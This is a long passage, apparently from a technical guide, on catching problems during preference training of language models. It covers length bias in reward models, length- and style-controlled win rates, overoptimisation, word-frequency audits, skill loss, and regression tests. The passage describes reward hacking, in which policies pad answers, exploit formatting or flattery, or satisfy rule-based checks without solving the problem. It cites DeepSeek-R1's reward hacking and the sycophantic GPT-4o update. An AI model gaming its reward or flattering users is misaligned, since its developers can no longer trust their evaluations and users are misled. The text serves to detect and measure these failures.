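Automated judges liked answers from the policy trained on length alone about as much as those from ordinary training. The judges don't seem to have been simply counting words. When the researchers drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the WebGPT answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 per cent of comparisons, while those from the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy filled the extra space with useful description. Without the penalty, the answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate dropped to 53 per cent. A developer who sees the win rate rise during training therefore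 can't assume that the reward model measures anything subtler than length.

The bias towards longer answers was much stronger in the reward models than in the data. The longer answer had won 55.7 per cent of the comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6 per cent in Stack and 63.1 per cent in RLCD, a mild lean that partly reflects raters' liking for length. The reward models gave the two answers similar scores in most pairs, and the pairs with a wide gap in scores were mostly ones where the longer answer had won. The models also scored the longer answer well above the shorter one in pairs where the shorter one had won.

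Balancing the data by length had mixed effects. On Stack, it removed the correlation between length and reward, and the policy trained on the new reward wrote answers of 148 tokens, which judges preferred to those from ordinary training 57 per cent of the time. On WebGPT, it left a reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. A reward model for harmlessness showed a correlation of about −0.3, and training against it did not lengthen answers. A developer should therefore watch for both unexplained increases and unexplained decreases in length.

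### Making padding unprofitable

Larger models and better reward models have not removed the problem. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt (eight here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. After training, the model's answers on Arena-Hard, a set of demanding prompts with an automated judge, averaged 2,343 tokens, up from 1,171, and its score had risen from 77.2 to 90.6.

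The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for each token. But a policy can then earn reward by being brief, whether or not the answer is any good, and Li and colleagues found that every penalty strength they tried lowered the task reward. They multiplied the reward by a length factor instead:

adjusted reward = R / (1 + α × length / average length of the group)

Shortening an answer that earns almost no reward gains almost nothing, while shortening a good answer gains more. Comparing each answer with others to the same prompt also allows longer answers to hard questions than to easy ones. With this change, Qwen3-8B reached 92.8 on Arena-Hard with answers averaging 1,178 tokens. Most of the extra length from ordinary training was evidently unnecessary for the score.

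The penalty was small. With the α used for chat, 0.00133, an answer twice the group's average length lost about 0.13 per cent of its reward relative to one of average length. The penalty probably worked because GRPO divides each group's scores by their spread. When eight answers score almost equally well, a tiny difference determines which of them training reinforces. By the same reasoning, a reward model with a length bias too small to notice in its raw scores could still make answers steadily longer.

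### What to record at each checkpoint

Average length can hide where a change is happening. Suppose 95 per cent of answers have 300 tokens and the rest have 600, for an average of 315. If the long ones grow to 4,000 tokens, the average rises to 485, which looks like moderate growth across all answers. The median stays at 300, but the 99th percentile jumps from 600 to 4,000. Together, the three figures show that a small group of answers has become much longer. A rise in the median would indicate a more widespread increase.

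Truncated answers need to be counted separately. In the Stack experiment, generation stopped at 256 tokens, so an average length of 257 after training means that practically every answer reached the limit. The recorded growth of 54 tokens therefore understates how much longer the answers would have become without the limit. Truncation can also distort the reward, because a reward model may give a low score to a good answer that lost its last paragraph.

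Length should also be reported separately for each kind of task. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with ordinary GRPO, its responses on MATH-500 grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens, while accuracy stayed at 92.1 per cent. On the harder problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, its responses shrank from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens, while accuracy rose from 52.4 to 57.1 per cent. An equal-weighted average of the two lengths would have fallen by about 7 per cent and hidden the wasted tokens on the easier problems. Measuring length on a fixed set of prompts avoids a similar problem with live traffic, where the average can rise because more people are asking for code.

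Reasoning models write out their working, often hidden from the user, before the answer. If the working shrinks from 2,000 to 1,600 tokens while the answer grows from 400 to 800, the total doesn't change, but the user has twice as much to read. Working and answers can also grow for different reasons. According to Li and colleagues, policies trained against reward models exploit a bias towards verbosity, while policies trained on problems with checkable answers lengthen their reasoning for small gains in the chance of being right.

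The correlation between length and reward shows how strongly the reward model encourages longer answers. It should be calculated from several answers to the same prompt; Singhal and colleagues used eight. Across different prompts, a positive correlation may only mean that the model writing the answers does well on questions that need long ones.

Even then, a single correlation between length and reward can mislead, because the relationship is not a straight line. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) fitted a small neural network to predict reward from length alone. Reward rose steeply with length among short answers, levelled off among longer ones, and in some cases dipped slightly among the longest. As training moves a policy's answers onto the flat part of this curve, the correlation will fall even though the reward model hasn't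 changed, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the length bias is fixed. Plotting average reward against length avoids this mistake.

Before optimising against a reward model, a developer can look for early signs of length bias by measuring the model's accuracy separately on pairs where the preferred answer was the longer one and pairs where it was not. In Zhao and colleagues' test data, the longer answer was preferred in 58 per cent of pairs. A reward model that ranked answers purely by length would be wrong on every other pair, but its overall accuracy would still be 58 per cent, not far below the 61.5 per cent of the standard WebGPT reward model.

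### When a longer answer is the better one

One WebGPT prompt was a multiple-choice question about which mixture a strong magnet would separate. Before training, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After training, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but it also discussed the other options at length and falsely claimed that sand and salt are impossible to distinguish with a magnet because of their similar structures. The longer answer was better, but most of its length did not contribute to the improvement.

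Extra length is justified when it supplies something the task needs, such as a missing step, a condition that changes the advice, or detail the user asked for. Hard problems often need more working. Li and colleagues tested a method that cuts off training responses at 4,000 tokens, using 1.5-billion-parameter models. On MATH-500, the model trained this way scored 86.5 per cent, against 87.2 for ordinary training, with a quarter of the tokens. On the harder AIME 2024, the same limit reduced the score from 41.0 to 32.5 per cent.

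Pressure to be brief can also harm performance on easy tasks. Another method in that comparison penalised responses according to how many standard deviations they were above the group's average length. On easy problems, where all the responses were about equally long, a few extra tokens could be penalised severely. The method's MATH-500 score fell to 60.5 per cent at the stronger setting. When asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, a model trained this way wrote a single garbled line of working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

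A developer who can't tell whether extra length is useful can ask editors to shorten a sample of the longer answers without removing anything the user needs. If the editors can cut half the words, the policy has mostly learned to pad, but if they keep finding that cuts would remove necessary content, the extra length is probably useful.

### Adjusting a win rate for length

Cutting answers by hand is slow, so researchers more often estimate statistically how much of a win rate comes from length. The best-known method comes from AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark with 805 instructions. A version of GPT-4 Turbo supplies the baseline answers, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. The benchmark was easy to manipulate. When researchers prompted the baseline model to be concise, its win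 rate fell from 50 to 22.9 per cent, and when they prompted it to give as much detail as possible, its win rate rose to 64.3 per cent.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences, which in simplified notation is

P(model preferred) = logistic( θ + φ tanh(Δ/s) + ψγ )

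The logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), is the same one used in the Bradley–Terry formula. θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is how strongly the judge's preferences vary with Δ. The tanh function flattens out for large differences, so extra words have less effect when an answer is already much longer. In the last term, γ is the instruction's difficulty for the baseline, and ψ is how the comparison changes with that difficulty. After fitting the equation, the researchers set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for every instruction and average the results.

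Suppose, ignoring difficulty, that people compare a new checkpoint with the reference model on 1,000 prompts. On 700 prompts the checkpoint's answer is longer by a fixed amount, and it wins 64 per cent of the time. On the other 300 it is shorter by the same amount, and it wins 46 per cent of the time. The raw win rate is (448 + 138)/1,000, or 58.6 per cent. The odds of winning are 0.64/0.36 = 1.78 in the first group and 0.46/0.54 = 0.85 in the second. Under the regression, length multiplies the odds by some factor in the first group and divides them by the same factor in the second. Multiplying the two odds together cancels that factor, and the square root of the product, 1.23, gives the odds at equal length. The adjusted win rate is therefore 1.23/2.23, or 55.2 per cent, which reduces the checkpoint's lead over 50 per cent from almost nine points to about five.

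The calculation depended on the 300 prompts where the checkpoint wrote less. If training had lengthened every answer by a similar amount, the effect of length could not be separated from the effect of being the new checkpoint. AlpacaEval's regression would then tend to attribute any gain to the model, because Dubois and colleagues deliberately hold φ close to zero unless the evidence for it is strong. They did this to stop developers from cutting off answers the model was doing badly on so that the regression would attribute the losses to length. As a result, the adjustment works least well on a policy that has become uniformly wordier.

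For the GPT-4 Turbo baseline, the correction narrowed the range between concise and detailed answers from 22.9–64.3 per cent to 41.9–51.6 per cent, the most favourable result. Claude 2.1 ranged from 9.2 to 24.4 per cent before the correction and from 18.2 to 30.3 per cent after it, so the gap shrank only from 15 points to 12, though it shrank more in relative terms. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a model told to be concise can leave out things that readers want.

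Dubois and colleagues also compared the rankings with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07).

Correcting for length can change whether a training run looks successful. When Li and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-4B in the ordinary way, its Arena-Hard score, which had no length correction, rose from 66.6 to 85.8. But its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 40.1 to 33.9 per cent, while its average answer there grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens. Training with the rescaled reward improved both measures, to 85.9 and 44.1. The two benchmarks use different prompts, so length may not explain all of the disagreement between them.

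### Headings, lists, bold text and tone

Length is only one way to make an answer look thorough. When GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, placed near the top of Chatbot Arena in 2024, Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* pointed to its distinctive use of lists and line breaks, and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's habit of refusing slightly too often. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) then added formatting to the leaderboard's statistics. Chatbot Arena already estimated a strength β for each model from the votes, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The new version also includes style:

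P(A beats B) = logistic( β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

The four z terms compare the two answers' length and their numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. Each is the difference between the answers divided by their total, rescaled so that the coefficients are comparable. Dividing by the total reflects how large a difference looks to a reader. A difference of 20 tokens is 2 per cent of the total for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 33 per cent for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

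Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of one, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one would win 56 per cent of the time, and an answer with one standard deviation more lists would win 51 per cent of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because answers with lists also tend to be longer.

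These modest effects changed the order of a crowded leaderboard. GPT-4o mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and Grok-2 mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. The same method can compare checkpoints with each other and with the reference model.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji and tone to the list. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the chatbot's side of each conversation into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent of the time. Neutral answers beat only negative ones. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time, which Arena attributes to users who asked the model to insult them. When the regression included tone and emoji, Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick, whose answers were full of emoji, dropped in the rankings,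 and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

The main limitation of all these adjustments is that they rely on observed differences between answers. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better. The regression can't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of reasoning in such an answer, so it may remove credit for real quality. A single length coefficient also applies the same correction whether the prompt asks for one word or an essay.

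A regression can adjust only for the features included in it. Under optimisation pressure, a policy may shift from long answers to confident ones, or from bold text to compliments, and the adjusted win rate will count any resulting advantage as quality. Setting the length term to zero also doesn't show what the policy would write in fewer words. Measuring the effects of length or formatting directly would require an experiment that varies them at random while keeping the content the same. LMSYS listed such experiments as future work.

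### Overoptimisation without longer answers

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found evidence that controlling length does not prevent overoptimisation. They studied DPO (direct preference optimization) and two related methods, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reward is instead implicit in the policy's own probabilities. An answer's score is proportional to log(π/π_ref), so training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

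Models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were trained to summarise Reddit posts under seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. The models' win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, much as the gold reward did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Models with looser constraints often did best after only a quarter of the training data and then declined.

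The researchers then added a correction for length to the training objective of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The correction changed the win rate at a given KL divergence, but the win rate still rose and then fell, and they thought the correction might have made the decline worse. At low KL divergence, the corrected policy did worse than the uncorrected one, although its win rates were higher after accounting for length. The policy had learned to exploit other features. The experiment tested one correction on one task, with fairly small models and an automated judge, so it does not show that length control never helps. It does mean that a flat length curve is weak evidence that a run is still improving.

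Rafailov and colleagues also measured how closely a policy's drift follows length. On new prompts, they fitted

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = c × length of y + error

and recorded R², the share of the variation that length explains. It was much higher for the smallest model than for the other two, and higher under tight KL constraints. They suggest that a policy with limited capacity, or limited room to move, relies more on simple features. This is a cheap statistic to compute during RLHF as well, but it needs careful reading. The logarithm is a sum over tokens, so longer answers will tend to have larger values whatever the policy has learned. For the same reason, the KL divergence of a whole answer can double just because answers have doubled in length. Dividing by the number of tokens helps to distinguish growing answers from growing change in each word.

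### Word choice, openings and flattery

Changes in wording are harder to reduce to one number, so it helps to record several simple counts from the same prompts at each checkpoint. For formatting, a developer can record the share of answers that contain any heading, list, bold text or emoji, and the number of each per thousand tokens. The rate per thousand tokens keeps longer answers from seeming more heavily formatted just because they are longer. For openings, it is enough to count how often the most common five-word openings occur. If the ten most common openings covered 8 per cent of the reference model's answers and cover 40 per cent of the policy's, training has made the answers more uniform, even if each one looks fine by itself.

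A word-frequency audit compares how many of the policy's answers contain each word with how many of the reference model's answers do, using the same prompts. Counting answers instead of total uses prevents one answer that repeats a word many times from dominating the result. Because an audit tests tens of thousands of words at once, some will rise by chance. Suppose a word occurs in 10 of the reference model's 10,000 answers and in 40 of the policy's 10,000. The difference is about 4.2 standard errors, which would be very strong evidence for a single word chosen in advance. In an audit of 50,000 words, however, keeping the risk of even one false alarm to 5 per cent requires a difference of about 4.9 standard errors. With 20,000 answers from each model and the same rates, the difference would be 6 standard errors, well above that threshold.

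KL divergence is little help in detecting such habits. If a word goes from appearing in one answer in 3,000 to one in 1,000, the change can add as little as about 0.0004 nats, which is too small to notice in a run where the total divergence is tens of nats.

Counting openings such as "Great question" will catch the crudest flattery. The more harmful kind is agreeing with whatever the user believes, as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 did. A developer can measure this by asking the policy each factual question twice, with the user stating opposite opinions, and counting how often it endorses both. Comparing that rate with the reference model's on the same pairs shows how much of the problem arose during optimisation. Since voters prefer a very positive tone to a neutral one, neither the reward model nor an unadjusted win rate is likely to discourage flattery.

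### The goblin case

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit that spread through several generations of its models. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. Its account doesn't give the underlying rates, and a very rare word can remain very rare even after a large percentage increase.

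A bigger increase followed with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words were appearing. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5 per cent of responses produced the remaining 33.3 per cent. Mentions per response were therefore

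(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

times as frequent in Nerdy mode as elsewhere.

The instructions for the personality explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying it. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with the creature words in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets. If the outputs had come from different tasks, the difference in scores might have reflected the kinds of task that invite talk of goblins. The percentage alone doesn't show how large the bias was, and an unbiased reward would still favour these words in about half the datasets by chance.

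OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the habit also appeared without them. When the company tracked both conditions during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. The 78-fold ratio between the conditions can hide such a rise. If mentions tripled from 10 to 30 per 100,000 ordinary responses, and from 780 to 2,340 per 100,000 Nerdy ones, the ratio would still be 78. The ratio helps locate the source of a habit, but detecting its spread requires tracking each rate over time.

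OpenAI attributes the spread to a feedback loop. The reward favoured a playful style, and some of the favoured outputs contained creature words. These words then became more common in the outputs the model produced during training. Some of those outputs went into the example answers for later supervised fine-tuning, which made the model more likely to use the words again. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

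This loop can also cause a word-frequency audit to miss a habit. If the habit enters the fine-tuning data, the reference model for the next round of reward training will already have it, and comparing the new policy with that reference may show no change. An audit therefore needs an older baseline as well, such as a model from before the suspected reward or a collection of human writing.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. Employees had noticed the habit immediately in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress it.

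## Skill loss: tests with checkable answers

For some tasks, a fixed rule can check whether an answer is correct, which counting words and headings can't do. A script can compare the last number in a maths solution with the known answer, run a program against a set of test cases, or check that a reply meant to have three bullet points has three. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in *Nature* in 2025, describes a typical procedure for maths. The model puts its final answer in a box, and a program checks it against the reference answer, using algebra software so that equivalent expressions count as equal.

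Factual questions are harder to grade by rule, because a correct name can be written in many ways. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, a language model compares each answer with a reference and labels it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The model can make mistakes, but matching an answer to a reference is a much narrower task than deciding which of two answers is better.

The graders for these tests were not trained on the preference comparisons, so they don't share the reward model's errors. A confident tone or an extra page of explanation may raise the proxy reward, but it won't make a wrong answer correct. The graders are less independent of training when developers also use fixed rules as training rewards, as many do, especially for maths and code. A policy trained that way may learn to satisfy the rule without solving the problem, so the test problems have to be separate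 from the training problems, and developers keep some code tests hidden to detect cheating.

### The alignment tax

Preference training can unintentionally lower scores on these tests because the model uses the same weights for every task. A reward model for chat answers does not detect when an update damages translation, for example. The KL penalty only partly protects against this, because developers calculate it on answers to the training prompts, which may include no translation.

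Researchers call the resulting loss of skill the alignment tax. The best-known example is in the 2022 InstructGPT paper. After RLHF, the models did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP (questions about a passage of text), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a description) and French-to-English translation. OpenAI then mixed ordinary pretraining updates, which make the original pretraining text more probable, into the reinforcement learning. This recovered some of the lost performance on all four tests without making labellers like the answers less. The model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed on the other three. Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well. Even at 100 times its usual strength, it did not fully restore the SQuAD and DROP scores, and it lowered the reward.

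*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) measured skill loss by comparing each model after RLHF with its instruction-tuned version from just before RLHF. This is the right baseline for an RLHF run because a comparison with the pretrained model would also include the effects of instruction tuning. The losses can be large. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports a drop of about 12.3 points on SuperNI, a broad collection of language tasks, for a policy trained with PPO.

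But the tax is not inevitable. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Anthropic found in 2022 that RLHF lowered its smaller models' scores on standard tests but raised those of its models with 13 and 52 billion parameters on nearly all of them, without mixing in pretraining data. *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025) tuned reasoning models on preferences from general conversation and found that their average scores across six maths tests held steady or rose by up to 4.0 points. Developers therefore can't assume the tax will always be the same size and have to measure it in each run.

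### One model, three different losses

The tax can also vary widely between tasks within a single model. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on preferences about company filings, using DPO with an added term that kept the preferred answers probable. About 70 per cent of the 647 preference pairs set a long analytical answer against a shortened version with its numbers and dates removed. The rest set a correct software command against one that named the wrong tool. Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds and tested three skills on 160 items each:

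| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points (90% interval across items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three facts from a passage | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 (−1.80 to +0.86) |
| Write a command in JSON, a structured data format | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 (−5.31 to −1.95) |
| Route a query by giving one of five labels | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 (−34.92 to −25.47) |

The average loss is about 11 points, but none of the three tasks had a loss close to that. Yuan points out that the routing task's answers, which are bare labels, least resemble the long answers that dominated the preference data, but three tasks are too few to establish that this caused the loss. Extraction may have survived partly because at least 81 of its 160 items concerned the same company and section as some preference pair. The experiment also used one small model and no separate reward model, so the size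 of these losses is weak evidence about a large RLHF run.

The mix of routing errors changed during training. Midway through, 19.6 per cent of replies were invented labels such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", and 21.7 per cent were valid but incorrect labels. By the end, invented labels had fallen to 10.6 per cent, but valid but incorrect labels had risen to 25.8 per cent. Accuracy therefore recovered from 58.7 to 63.6 per cent even though the model had become worse at choosing among the real labels. Recording format failures separately from wrong answers reveals this decline.

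Strict scoring can also make a model appear to have lost a skill it still has. Midway through the same runs, the extraction model often wrote "1" where the reference answer had "Item 1". Its average accuracy fell to 61.6 per cent under exact matching, but was 98.8 per cent when the scorer accepted both forms. A person reading the output would hardly notice the change, but a program expecting "Item 1" might fail.

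The opposite error overstates how capable a model has become. *MAPES* (2026) attributes part of an unusually large gain on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to the trained model following the required answer format more reliably. A developer can guard against both errors by setting the rules for which answers count as equivalent before looking at any results and, as with refusal graders, applying them to every checkpoint.

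### DeepSeek-R1

When DeepSeek trained R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, it used rules to reward correct answers in maths, code and logic. The revised paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that the company avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training. But rules can't grade a story or a piece of advice, so DeepSeek trained two reward models for general prompts, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

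To build the dataset for its helpfulness model, DeepSeek had an earlier model, V3, compare pairs of answers to non-reasoning questions. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek averaged the verdicts and kept only pairs with a clear difference. The company also made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths across the whole dataset of 66,000 pairs. During training, the helpfulness model scored only the final answer and ignored the reasoning before it.

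The policy still learned to exploit the helpfulness model. As training against it continued, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. The chart in the *Nature* supplement covers about 700 steps and shows the share of problems solved on a scale from 0.28 to 0.36, so the fall was at most about eight percentage points. DeepSeek calls this pattern reward hacking and says it can damage complex reasoning.

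The chart is good evidence that the policy lost programming skill while its reward rose. It is weaker evidence that the policy was exploiting a flaw in the reward model, because the same two curves would appear if it became more helpful while forgetting how to program. Human ratings of general answers from several checkpoints would distinguish the two explanations, but DeepSeek doesn't report any for this run or identify a specific flaw.

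DeepSeek responded by limiting exposure to the preference rewards. It used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning. That stage also included rule-based rewards for reasoning, which directly reinforced the policy's existing skills. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the short exposure to the risk of reward hacking, but it doesn't compare 400 steps with other durations in the finished model.

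The scores before and after this final stage were:

| Test | Before final stage | After final stage |
|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (open-ended prompts, automated judge) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| C-SimpleQA (short factual questions in Chinese) | 66.9 | 63.7 |

The model's large gain on ArenaHard, which came with almost no apparent loss of knowledge, may overstate its improvement at open-ended tasks because the benchmark was not fully independent of the training. V3 labelled the 66,000 pairs using a prompt based on the Arena-Hard format, in which the judge writes its own answer first, corrects any mistakes in the two candidates, and then considers whether each is helpful, relevant and concise. The reward model learned to predict these verdicts, and the policy learned to write responses that would receive favourable ones. A policy could therefore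 raise its ArenaHard score by adapting to this way of judging, even where users would see no improvement.

The gain of 16.7 points may still be real. DeepSeek used a different model, GPT-4 Turbo, to judge the test, so the policy was not simply learning its judge's preferences. The finished model also shared first place in human voting on Chatbot Arena in late January 2025, after the site's adjustment for style. That ranking supports R1's quality but not the size of the gain, because it doesn't compare the finished model with the checkpoint before the final stage. A second open-ended test with different judging instructions, or a few hundred human comparisons between the two checkpoints, would have been a more independent check.

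The 0.2-point fall in MMLU is about 28 of its roughly 14,000 questions, which is within sampling error if the two checkpoints are compared as separate samples. MMLU also tests broad knowledge, whereas the reward-hacking run damaged programming skill, so a stable MMLU score would have given little reassurance about that run.

The fall on C-SimpleQA may reflect a change in refusals. DeepSeek attributed R1's lower score than V3's mainly to R1's tendency to refuse certain questions after safety training, and said R1 would have scored above 70 per cent without that training. A model that refuses a question gets no credit even if it knows the answer. A rise in questions labelled "not attempted" suggests more refusals or more caution, while a rise in incorrect answers suggests lost knowledge.

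### Choosing a suite in 2026

Many well-known tests are now so easy that they may hide a loss of skill, because a policy can get noticeably worse and still solve the problems. R1 already scored 97.3 per cent on MATH-500 in January 2025. During the training of R1-Zero, a version trained only with rule-based rewards, accuracy on the easier levels of a maths test soon reached 90 to 95 per cent and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55 to 90 per cent. Skill lost later would probably also show first on the hard problems.

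A test near its ceiling can also exaggerate a loss. Yuan's model began with 158 of its 160 JSON items correct. Only two items could improve, so almost any change in borderline answers would lower the score. Across the eight seeds, the trained models lost 45 correct answers and gained none. Problems that the reference model solves between about 30 and 80 per cent of the time leave room for the score to rise or fall. As with refusal tests built from a model's past failures, the baseline score should come from fresh answers, not the ones used to choose the problems.

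Contamination, where test questions have leaked into the training data, inflates scores. The greater danger when tracking a run is that a policy may still recite memorised answers after its ability to solve new problems has declined. DeepSeek removed any training text that shared a sequence of ten tokens with a test question or solution, including about six million mathematics documents. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this method misses paraphrases, so tests released before 2024 may still be contaminated. Problems written after the training data was collected are safer. They can come from recent competitions or the developer's own staff, and they need replacing once they have circulated.

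The compute a test needs limits how often a developer can run it. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each and averaged the results. At 12,000 tokens an answer, that takes 23 million tokens per checkpoint, and the score still depends on 30 problems. A thousand problems with one 2,000-token answer each would take 2 million tokens and test a much wider range. Repeated sampling is still needed for long reasoning, because DeepSeek found that always taking the most probable next token caused more repetition and made scores vary considerably between checkpoints. A practical arrangement is to run a small, broad set at every checkpoint and keep the long or compute-heavy tests for checkpoints that might be released.

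The tests should span many kinds of task, because a loss can be confined to one. *MAPES* found no large drop on its two reasoning tests but did not claim that reasoning was preserved in general. A reasonable suite would include mathematics, code, factual knowledge, reading, translation and exact-format tasks, along with any skill the preference data doesn't cover. It should also measure more than average accuracy.

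Calibration, the agreement between a policy's confidence and its accuracy, can worsen even if total accuracy is unchanged. Suppose an early checkpoint is 90 per cent confident in each of 200 answers and gets 180 right. If a later checkpoint is equally confident in 400 answers and gets 320 right, its accuracy on those answers is only 80 per cent, so users have less reason to trust its confidence.

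The probabilities a policy assigns to correct answers can fall a long way before its accuracy does. In Yuan's JSON task, the log-probability of correct answers fell by an average of 1.04 nats per token, which made each token about 35 per cent as likely as before, while accuracy dropped by only 3.5 points. Measuring this takes little compute because the policy only has to score known correct answers, not generate its own. The size of the fall also depends on the setup. It was only 0.22 nats when measured at the lower numerical precision used in training and from a slightly later checkpoint. The figures are therefore useful for comparing checkpoints run in the same way, but a given fall doesn't translate into a fixed loss of accuracy.

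The other is the diversity of answers. If a policy has probability p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose an early checkpoint solves every problem in a set half the time. Its accuracy is 50 per cent, but with eight attempts at each problem it would solve 99.6 per cent of them. A later checkpoint always solves 60 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest, so its accuracy is 60 per cent however many attempts it gets. The later checkpoint is better for users who ask once, but much worse for anyone who samples several answers and picks the best. For open-ended prompts, where no rule defines success, a developer can count how many substantially different answers the policy gives to the same request.

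### Testing for a regression

Checkpoints that answer the same problems should be compared problem by problem. Suppose two checkpoints each answer 1,000 problems once, with these results:

| | Later checkpoint right | Later checkpoint wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint right | 650 | 60 |
| Earlier checkpoint wrong | 35 | 255 |

Accuracy has fallen from 71.0 to 68.5 per cent. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of problems gives the difference a standard error of

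√( 0.710 × 0.290 / 1,000 + 0.685 × 0.315 / 1,000 ) = 0.0205

The fall of 0.025 is only 1.2 standard errors, which a developer would normally dismiss as chance.

Most of that standard error comes from uncertainty about which problems happened to be in the test, and both checkpoints faced the same ones. The 905 problems with unchanged results also reveal nothing about which checkpoint is better. If the two were equally good, each of the 95 changed results would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The difference between losses and gains would then have a standard deviation of √95, so

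z = (60 − 35) / √95 = 2.6

A difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about 1 per cent of the time. This paired comparison, called McNemar's test, detects the loss using the same answers for which the unpaired comparison was inconclusive.

The simple version needs one answer per problem from each checkpoint. With several answers per problem, a developer can take the change in success rate on each problem, average these changes, and divide by the standard error of that average across problems. Treating every answer as a separate observation would overstate the evidence. Yuan's 45 lost JSON answers came from 17 items, and five of those accounted for 28 losses.

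A test may be too small to detect a loss, so finding no significant loss doesn't show that a skill has survived. Yuan therefore used an equivalence test, which counts a skill as preserved only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the change lies within a tolerable range set in advance, here five points either way. Extraction passed, but JSON did not, because its interval across items reached a loss of 5.31 points, even though the average loss was only 3.52.

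In the example with 1,000 problems, the 90 per cent interval runs from a loss of 0.9 points to a loss of 4.1. The loss is therefore statistically significant but within a five-point tolerance, though it would fail a two-point one. Whether to accept it depends on what the training gained. DeepSeek accepted a slight loss on a coding test to keep its model's reasoning in one language, which readers preferred.

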